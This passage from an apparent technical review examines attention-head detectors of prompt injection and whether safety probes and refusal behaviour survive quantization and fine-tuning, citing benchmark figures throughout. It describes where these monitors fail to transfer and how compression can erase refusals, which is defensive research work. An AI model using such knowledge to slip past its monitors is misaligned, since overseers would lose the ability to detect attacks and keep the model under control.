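| Average | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, the detector performed about as well as guessing, or worse, in every model except Gemma. Kawasaki and Lee think the length and structure of the tool output caused this. In Llama, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped.

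However, the AgentDojo test used only 51 samples because GPU memory was limited. If half of these were attacks, guessing would give an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 95% of the time. The four low scores are therefore indistinguishable from chance, while Gemma's 0.83 probably reflects a real signal. The InjecAgent scores are also uncertain, because only 16 of its 1,008 samples are harmless. The LLMail-Inject scores are more reliable, since that test has 272 attacks and 272 harmless versions of the same emails, and the detector kept most of its accuracy on it.

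Kawasaki and Lee also corrected a bug in the original code. The code added a second start-of-text marker to each prompt for most of the models and miscounted the lengths of the instruction and data for all of them, so the detector summed attention over slightly wrong spans. The bug does not explain the original success. After the correction, deepset scores stayed the same to two decimal places for four of the five models and fell from 0.99 to 0.92 for Llama.

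### Giving every head a weight

Attention Tracker discards most heads and treats the rest as equals. Kawasaki and Lee propose an alternative, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives head *h* this weight (leaving out a small constant that prevents extreme values):

$$w_h=\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}-\mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma_{\text{attack}}^2+\sigma_{\text{normal}}^2}$$

AttnDA multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. A higher total indicates an attack. In the example above, the head that passed Attention Tracker's rule gets a weight of about −122 and the head that failed gets −35, so the less consistent head still contributes. AttnDA also gives a positive weight to a head whose focus on the instruction rises during an attack, which Attention Tracker's rule can never select.

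The next table gives average AUROC across the five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers chose or weighted the heads using the synthetic sentences, and "same benchmark" means they used separate samples from the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
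| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

AttnDA had its largest advantage when trained on AgentDojo itself, where it scored 0.94 (95% interval about 0.84 to 1.00). When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other benchmarks, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. Its weights therefore do not carry over to these agent tasks either, and a developer would need training examples from the system they want to protect. Kawasaki works for HiddenLayer, an AI-security company that sponsored the research, and Lee is at Oregon State University.

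The weights suggest why the detectors failed to transfer. Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on many resampled versions of each dataset, using Qwen2-1.5B. The weights from different AgentDojo resamples had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with each other, but only 0.06 to 0.17 with the weights from any other dataset. On deepset, focus fell during attacks in nearly all heads that mattered. On AgentDojo, it rose in 42% of heads, although about a quarter of the heads had no reliable direction.

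The heads that separate attacks from harmless text can differ greatly between two kinds of text, even in the same model. If a company updated its model and started using it as an agent at the same time, engineers could easily blame the update for a failure that the new kind of text caused.

Detectors that read the residual stream instead of heads may not carry over any better. Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on the final layer's activations. When they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another, its AUROC averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. A classifier trained on earlier layers might transfer better.

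### The same recipe on newer models

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the other re-test from October 2026, used Attention Tracker's selection rule to choose 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B. Both authors, Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey, work for Operant AI, which is also an AI-security company.

For each model, Gupta and Tembey compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template. They had another AI model judge whether each attack had succeeded, and calculated the AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks.

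| Model | All attacks | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The recipe found useful heads in both models, but they were much better at detecting successful attacks than unsuccessful ones. This makes sense, because a model has to use an injected instruction to obey it. A probe on Qwen's residual stream, trained to recognize injections whether or not they work, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on unsuccessful ones. Successful attacks may also differ in wording, length or type, which could explain some of the contrast.

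The AUROC for all attacks is an average of the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of each. Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, so that 40% succeeded against Qwen and 28% against Gemma. If only 10% had succeeded against Qwen and the detector had done as well as it did on each group, the overall AUROC would have been 0.72 instead of 0.79. A safety update that helps a model resist injections could therefore appear to damage its detector even if the heads detected each kind of attack as well as before.

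For the same reason, the lower scores do not show that heads in the newer models are less useful than those in the 2024 models. The prompts were different, and nobody has tested both generations on the same prompts.

### Detecting an injection and predicting its success

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on the focus scores of all heads. The first predicts whether a prompt contains an injection, and the second predicts whether the model will follow it. In Qwen3-8B, the first classifier used about 10 heads on each task, while the second typically used 100 to 300.

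Qin and colleagues used one classifier to detect injections and another to predict which attacks would succeed, and the two classifiers' weights had little in common. Across six models and four tasks, the first classifier detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 but predicted attack success with an AUROC of only 0.707. The classifier trained to predict success scored 0.953.

The head counts partly reflect the training settings. Training penalized both classifiers for using more heads, and the penalty setting was 60 times as high for the presence classifier. The difference in counts is probably still real, because the presence classifier stayed perfect with very few heads, while stronger penalties gradually made the other one less accurate. Heads left off a list of 10 may still carry signal, because when several heads carry much the same information, this kind of training tends to keep a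 few and drop the rest. So retraining the classifier after a small model update could produce a different list even if no head had changed its role.

Combining the two predictions lets a developer block fewer prompts. With Qwen3-8B and a basic prompt for classifying sentiment, Attention Tracker rejected all 500 attacks, including the 322 that the model would have resisted. The combined detector rejected only 12% of those 322. The successful attacks it let through made up 1.6% of the 500.

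Attention Tracker also detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. That is hard to reconcile with its scores of 0.691 and 0.636 on unsuccessful attacks in the newer Qwen and Gemma models. The most likely explanation is a difference in the test text. Qin and colleagues added attacks of a few standard forms to simple tasks such as translation, while Gupta and Tembey embedded many of theirs in realistic documents such as support tickets and server logs.

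### Heads that need to shift in opposite directions

Like injections, jailbreaks affect heads in different ways, suppressing some safety heads while others stay active. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Heads of Security* that a good defence also needs to treat heads differently. They kept a model's weights fixed and trained a set of gates for each head. The gates multiply the head's attention to trusted and untrusted text by numbers between 0 and 1, and the softmax then rescales the total to one. If a head divides its attention equally between the two, gates of 1.0 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text change the split to 0.91 and 0.09.

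The trained gates made most heads attend relatively less to untrusted text and a minority attend to it more. To find out what this minority does, Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to summarize emails and flag any hidden instructions. It flagged 11% of them without gates, 28% with only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, and 3.6% with only the gates that reduce it. Some heads therefore seem to help the model detect an attack by attending more to the untrusted text.

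Using the same gate for every head worked less well than using learned gates. In GPT-OSS-20B, a strong uniform gate reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.5%, but the model completed only 51% of its tasks under attack. Learned gates reduced the success rate to 1.1%, and the model completed 60% of its tasks. The useful gates also varied between models. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the largest shifts were mostly in layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80, while in GPT-OSS-20B they were spread more evenly.

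Adding gates to a model could cause a detector to miss injections. In the earlier example, an injection drew 0.30 of a head's attention and left 0.10 for the instruction, so the focus score was 0.25. A gate of 0.1 on the data would cut the 0.30 to 0.03 and raise the score to 0.10/0.13 = 0.77, which looks like the score of a harmless prompt. The model might then resist the attack, but Attention Tracker would probably not report it unless the developer chose the heads and threshold again.

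### When a new version lacks the right kind of head

Attention Tracker needs heads that can attend from the end of a prompt back to the instruction. Some newer models have few of them because developers use alternatives to full attention in most layers to reduce compute on long texts.

Thirty layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, instead of full attention. Gated DeltaNet compresses earlier text into a running summary rather than computing a weight for each earlier token, so those layers have no attention weights for the detector to read. The other 10 layers have 16 heads each, according to a copy of the model card published by FriendliAI, so the 19 chosen heads came from only 160 candidates. Linear attention also limits learned gates, and Shilov and colleagues note that their method is not directly compatible with it.

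Gemma-4-26B computes attention weights in all 30 layers, but *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* (Raschka) reports that only five use full attention. The other 25 use a sliding window, which *Gemma 4* (jianyuh, 2026) gives as 1,024 tokens. A head in one of those 25 layers can attend to the instruction in a short synthetic prompt and may pass the selection rule. But if a tool returns 3,000 tokens of data after the instruction, the instruction falls outside the window, and the head's focus score is zero whether or not there is an attack.

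Any such heads among Gemma's 12 would make the detector more prone to false alarms on long inputs. A developer could avoid this by choosing heads only from the five full-attention layers.

### The same heads after an update

None of these studies chose heads in one version of a model and then ran the unchanged detector on the next version. They chose heads or trained weights separately for each model. Their results are evidence that the same procedure can find heads with a similar function in different models, but not that an existing detector would still work after an update. Researchers have tested frozen probes this way, but an attention-based detector could respond differently.

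Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B might allow a direct test. Qwen's model card for the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lists the same arrangement of 40 layers that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has. A Hugging Face user noticed the match and asked, in a post titled *Architectural Comparison*, whether the newer model is the older one with further training.

If Qwen3.6 was trained from Qwen3.5, researchers could choose heads in Qwen3.5, run the unchanged detector on Qwen3.6, and compare it with a detector that uses the 19 heads chosen in Qwen3.6. They would need to test both detectors on the same prompts and report successful and unsuccessful attacks separately. If Qwen trained the two models separately, a poor result would not show whether heads survive an ordinary update.

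## Do unchanged monitors survive quantization and fine-tuning?

Developers often compress or fine-tune a model but keep the monitor they built for the original. In the most direct test so far, which used probes on the residual stream, monitors usually kept working after quantization but often failed after fine-tuning. For monitors that read particular attention heads, we have to infer the answer from that test and from separate work on how quantization affects attention.

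### How rounding changes what a head attends to

The simplest form of quantization rounds each number in a vector to the nearest multiple of a fixed step *s*. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use a rule that, in its basic form, is:

$$Q(h)_j=s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{h_j}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\max_j|h_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

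Here *b* is the number of bits. The largest number in the vector sets the step, so one outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Anything smaller than half a step becomes zero.

Suppose a head has keys of only four numbers, and its query is (2, 2, 1, 0.2). It can attend to a token in the trusted instruction, with key (0.4, 0.4, 1.2, 7), or to a token in untrusted data, with key (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 7). The dot products are 4.2 and 2.6. After dividing them by √4, the softmax gives the instruction 69% of the attention. Quantizing the keys to 4 bits makes the rounding step 1, because of the outlier of 7. Both keys then round to (0, 0, 1, 7), so each token gets 50%. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.055 and the instruction still gets 68%.

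Quantizing the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, rounds the keys directly. Rounding the weights has a similar but less direct effect. Errors in a head's four matrices change where it attends and what it copies, and the head also receives slightly altered inputs from earlier layers.

Quantization introduces rounding errors of at most half a step each, and many of them cancel when a dot product adds them up. Fine-tuning instead pushes weights in whatever direction improves the model's score on the training objective, so tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in one behaviour.

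Rounding errors don't always act like random noise, though. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that when outliers forced many small values to zero, 4-bit activations damaged a model's ability to look things up in its prompt far more than noise of the same size did. The damage passed through a few dozen attention heads rather than any single one, and keeping those heads at 8 bits didn't repair it.

### Head rankings before and after quantization

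No published study seems to compare the ranking of safety heads before and after quantization. The closest evidence concerns heads that attend strongly to the first token of a text. In *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) ranked every head in three small models by this tendency, before and after quantizing the weights to 4 bits in the common NF4 format.

| Model | Rank correlation, all heads | Top heads kept | Jaccard index |
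|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.980 | 26 of 34 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 30 of 34 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 46 of 52 | 0.79 |

Despite the nearly perfect correlations, each list lost 4 to 8 heads. Sampling noise explains little of this, because lists from two separate halves of the prompts had a Jaccard index of at least 0.94 in every model. Large differences between layers also raise the overall correlation. Among the heads in layer 22 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was only 0.03, so quantization had scrambled their order.

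Changing the text could affect the top heads more than quantization. When Chen and colleagues switched from web pages to long question-answering documents, the top heads of the unquantized Qwen2.5-1.5B had a Jaccard index of only 0.36 with the original list. Llama's heads changed much less, with an index of 0.83.

These results are a reason for caution about fixed lists of heads, but they don't show that a monitor would fail. The heads that changed places may have been close to the cut-off, and the change might barely affect a detector that averages 34 heads. A change in one head matters more when the detector reads only three, as Attention Tracker does in Llama-3-8B. Attention to the first token is also a much simpler property than a causal role in refusal. Ranking the heads again took few prompts, with 8 enough for a fairly stable list in the Qwen models and 32 in Llama.

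### Refusals can fall while the refusal direction stays the same

The refusal direction appears to survive quantization well. Chhabra and Khalili (*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025) compressed the chat versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B by quantization and by pruning, which sets half the weights to zero. The refusal direction in each quantized model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original model's direction. After pruning, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Removing the direction still made the compressed models comply with more harmful requests, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones.

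Keeping the original refusal direction isn't enough to keep a quantized model safe, although Chhabra and Khalili had earlier concluded that it makes quantized models safer than pruned ones. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters at various levels of compression, 51 combinations in all. In every quantized version where Kadadekar measured the refusal direction, its cosine similarity with the original was above 0.97, yet some of those versions refused far fewer harmful requests.

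One possible reason is that cosine similarity ignores length. If harmful requests used to move the model's activations 10 units along the refusal direction and now move them 6, the similarity is still 1. The model might then refuse less often, and a monitor with a threshold of 8 would stop raising alarms. Kadadekar suggests measuring the length as future work, so this explanation is untested.

His main finding is that ordinary quality tests can miss a drop in refusals. In nine of the 51 combinations, quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline or improved, but refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions he tested with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for storing weights in 4 bits. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, where refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8. That score, BERTScore, measures how closely an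 answer resembles a reference text, so the rise probably doesn't mean that compression improved the model. A second AI judge relabelled a large sample of the answers, and none of the nine classifications changed.

Milder compression did much less harm. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in formats that use roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight. *Q-resafe* (2025) also found that attack success rates rose consistently as the number of bits fell.

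Compressing the KV cache, which acts directly on attention, can have even larger effects. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured how many refusals turned into compliance in eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90%, but its perplexity had already risen drastically at 6 bits, so an ordinary quality check would have caught this. Gemma-2-9B lost less than 1% at 3 bits and 92% at 2 bits.

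Xu and colleagues trace many of these failures to outliers. If the small numbers that carry the refusal signal share a rounding step with a few very large ones, coarse rounding erases the signal, as it erased the difference between the two keys in the example above. They tested this by giving each position in the key and value vectors its own step. In some models this restored most refusals, but in others the signal overlapped with the outliers and finer steps helped little. Compressing only the first layer's cache in Qwen-2.5-7B to 3 bits was enough to turn 69% of refusals into compliance.

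A model's recognition of harm may be more robust than its refusal. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) checked whether words about danger or illegality were more available in a model's internal state for harmful requests than for harmless ones that sound alarming. Quantizing six models to 8-bit weights changed the AUROC of this signal by at most about 0.01. With 4-bit weights, it fell by 0.04 in Qwen3-1.7B, barely changed in four models, and rose by 0.09 in a model whose refusal direction had been removed. The layers that carried the signal stayed much the same in most models, although the researchers caution that this doesn't establish which layers cause refusal.

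So quantization can leave a monitor of harmful requests working while the model behind it refuses less, and a developer needs to test both.

### Duan's test of unchanged monitors

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them on updated versions of the same models. Each probe read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in one of six layers. The four monitors had different targets:

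- **Harmfulness:** whether a request is harmful.
- **High stakes:** whether a situation is high-stakes, using artificial prompts written from templates.
- **Privacy:** whether a text contains personal information.
- **Refusal-compliance:** whether a request is truly unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one. Despite the name, its labels describe the request, not the model's response.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA fine-tunes for general instruction following, refusal, and removing personal information. Another three were the same fine-tunes with the LoRA matrices merged into the original weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a 4-bit model, to improve safety.

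With five versions of each probe, the design gave 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 test cells. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520. Before the main run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and a failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
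| GPTQ or AWQ weights | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Across all forms of quantization, 1.9% of cells had a big drop. With any cut-off for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of such cells stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Monitors failed in almost exactly the same cells under LoRA and merged LoRA, so the change in weights caused the damage, regardless of how the developer served the model.

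The evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests, because the cells come from only 21 updated models. The merged versions are near-duplicates of the unmerged ones, which leaves eight distinct fine-tunes. QLoRA's higher figure could partly come from the aim of the training rather than the quantized base, since Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA figure averages three kinds of training. None of the twelve updates compressed the KV cache, where rounding acts most directly on attention.

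The monitors also differed greatly from each other:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% | −0.07 |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% | −0.10 |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% | −0.12 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% | −0.03 |

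Recall is the share of true cases that a monitor catches. With the harmfulness monitor's threshold set to flag 10 of every 1,000 harmless requests, a fall of 0.10 in recall means it would miss 100 more of every 1,000 harmful ones. The median AUROC fell by only 0.024, so a small drop in AUROC can mean many more missed cases at the strict thresholds needed in practice.

A third of each monitor's cells are quantized models that hardly changed, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger. However, the harmfulness test had only about 150 harmless prompts, so the 1% threshold depended on one or two of them. The figures also seem to apply only if someone resets the threshold after each update; otherwise, the monitor could miss more cases or raise more false alarms.

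One reason privacy probes degraded most may be that one of the fine-tunes trained the models to handle personal information differently. But refusal training left the refusal-compliance probes fairly stable, so training on a topic doesn't always break its monitor.

Later work casts some doubt on that last result. Bakker and Louizos (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, 2026) took prompts from the same source and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusal data. Ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points of AUROC on average (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The details of the fine-tuning probably explain the difference, but developers shouldn't assume that monitors of unsafe requests will work as well after fine-tuning.

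### The signal moves but usually survives

A frozen probe can fail because fine-tuning has erased the information it reads, or because that information is now in a different direction in the residual stream. Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated models. Across 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If an old probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a new one would typically score about 0.898. A linear probe could therefore still read the information after fine-tuning.

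Retraining a probe requires labelled examples, so Duan tried a cheaper repair:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the new one.
2. Save the pair of activations for each prompt at the layer the probe reads.
3. Fit a matrix *A* that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one.
4. Before the old probe reads a new activation, multiply the activation by *A*.

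The probe doesn't change, and one matrix serves every monitor that reads that layer. In a test of 216 cells, 105 didn't need repair and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but the typical result was much better. Privacy probes returned to 0.85–0.86, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes slightly exceeded their original score. Random matrices and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the scores much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' responses to the same text.

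Realignment needs the old model or its saved activations, and it can't restore information that an update has removed. Duan's fine-tunes were small, and heavier training might do more lasting damage.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would degrade, using only facts available before the update. For types of update it had not seen, its predicted ranking of losses correlated with the actual ranking at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. When the monitored model itself was new, the predictor had little advantage over such a table, at 0.67 against 0.64. A team with dozens of monitors could use such predictions to decide which to check first, but would still need to check them all.

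### Carrying a probe to another model

When a developer replaces a model, the new residual stream may have a different width and an unrelated set of directions. Bakker and Louizos avoid this problem by describing each activation by its angles to a shared set of reference prompts, called anchors:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

Here *g*(*x*) joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, and *a_i* is the *i*th anchor. With 300 anchors, the probe takes 300 angles as input, whatever the size of the model. The 17th input is always the angle to the 17th anchor, so a probe trained on one model can work on another. Rotating all of a model's activations together wouldn't change the angles, which removes one obstacle to moving a probe between separately trained models.

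On two sets of conversations, probes trained to detect unsafe answers scored 94.9 and 87.5 in the model they came from. In other models they scored 86.4 and 83.6, after the researchers used a pool of labelled models to choose the best source. The probes kept about 85% of their performance above chance. Ordinary probes that were moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than guessing in most of these tests, even though the two models have residual streams of the same size.

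Transfer can still fail completely. A transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored only 52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 78. Transfer losses were also larger at strict thresholds. A developer would therefore need some labelled examples from the new model to check whether a transferred monitor works, even though building it requires none.

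Anchored probes also degraded less after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost 3 to 4. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points and the anchored probes lost about 1 or less. The angles may not be the main reason, because anchored probes that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in some tests. Combining several layers might explain much of the benefit, and a comparison with an ordinary probe on the same six layers would help test this.

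Bakker and Louizos compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations saved from the original model. Recomputing the anchor activations with the updated model was not reliably better. For one QLoRA update of Qwen2.5-3B, it increased the loss from 3.3 to 5.8 points.

### What this implies for monitors tied to heads

All of these probes read the residual stream. Nobody has run the same test on monitors that read chosen heads, so any conclusion about them is an inference.

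Monitors that read individual heads may be more fragile than probes on the residual stream. If a function moves to another head, a monitor that reads only the old head will miss it, but a probe on a later layer of the residual stream may still detect it. Researchers also found that the residual stream was more stable than individual heads across training runs with different seeds.

But some head-based monitors may survive fine-tuning better than Duan's probes did. A detector like Attention Tracker measures the share of attention that goes to the instruction, which has the same meaning in every version of a model. If fine-tuning rotates the residual stream and the head's matrices adjust to match, a residual-stream probe will fail while the attention shares stay the same.

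The two kinds of monitor also need different repairs. Realignment should in principle work on a head's output vector, as long as the head still carries the information. Attention shares have no directions to realign, so if a head no longer attends to the instruction, the engineer has to choose another head.

Researchers could run the comparison suggested for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 on the kinds of updates Duan studied, and also record whether the heads Attention Tracker originally selected still pass its selection rule.

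### A procedure for checking monitors after an update

The evidence supports the following routine, although no one has tested it as a whole on head-based monitors.

1. **Save a baseline before the update.** Record the monitor's scores on a fixed set of labelled prompts from the system it protects. Rank the heads on two separate samples of prompts to measure the list's normal variation. Keep the old model until the checks are finished.
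2. **Run the unchanged monitor on the new model at its old threshold.** Count missed cases and false alarms as well as AUROC. For a prompt-injection detector, score successful and unsuccessful attacks separately.
3. **Test refusals directly.** Neither a quality score nor a working monitor shows that the model still refuses.
4. **If AUROC has held but the number of false alarms has changed, reset the threshold.** This is standard practice, but Duan's results don't test it, because realignment had already repaired every cell that needed it.
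5. **If AUROC has fallen, repair the monitor.** For a residual-stream probe, try realignment first, which Duan tested. For a probe on a head's output, the same method is untested. For an attention-based detector, select the heads again. That has worked on new models, but nobody has tested it as a repair after an update.
6. **If the new list of heads differs from the old one by more than the baseline variation, ablate both sets in the new model**, with several random sets as controls. This would show whether the role has moved or the ranking has only shifted near the cut-off. Researchers have used each of these tests separately, but not to maintain a monitor.

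How much of this a developer needs to do depends on the update:

| Update | What to re-measure | When to select heads again | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | Monitor on a small sample, refusals | If the monitor has got worse | Tested on residual-stream probes only |
| 4-bit weights | Monitor, refusals, head ranking | If the list has changed beyond its normal variation | Rankings tested for first-token heads, not safety heads |
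| Compressed KV cache | The same, at the exact production setting | The same | Refusals tested, monitors untested |
| LoRA or other fine-tuning | Everything | If the training concerned safety or the monitored topic, or the monitor has got worse | LoRA tested on residual-stream probes, heads untested |
| QLoRA or quantization-aware training | Everything | As for fine-tuning | QLoRA tested on residual-stream probes, heads untested |
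| New pretraining run or architecture | Everything | Always | Strong, because head numbers don't carry over |

Quantization-aware training continues training while simulating the rounding. It belongs with fine-tuning because it changes the weights to meet an objective. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that it tends to weaken safety, while results for quantization after training were mixed.

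The size of the test set matters most for monitors with a low false-positive rate. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 150 harmless prompts, one extra false alarm would move the estimate by 0.7 percentage points, so a developer couldn't tell whether the rate had doubled. Developers can usually collect thousands of harmless prompts from ordinary use, even if labelled attacks are scarce.
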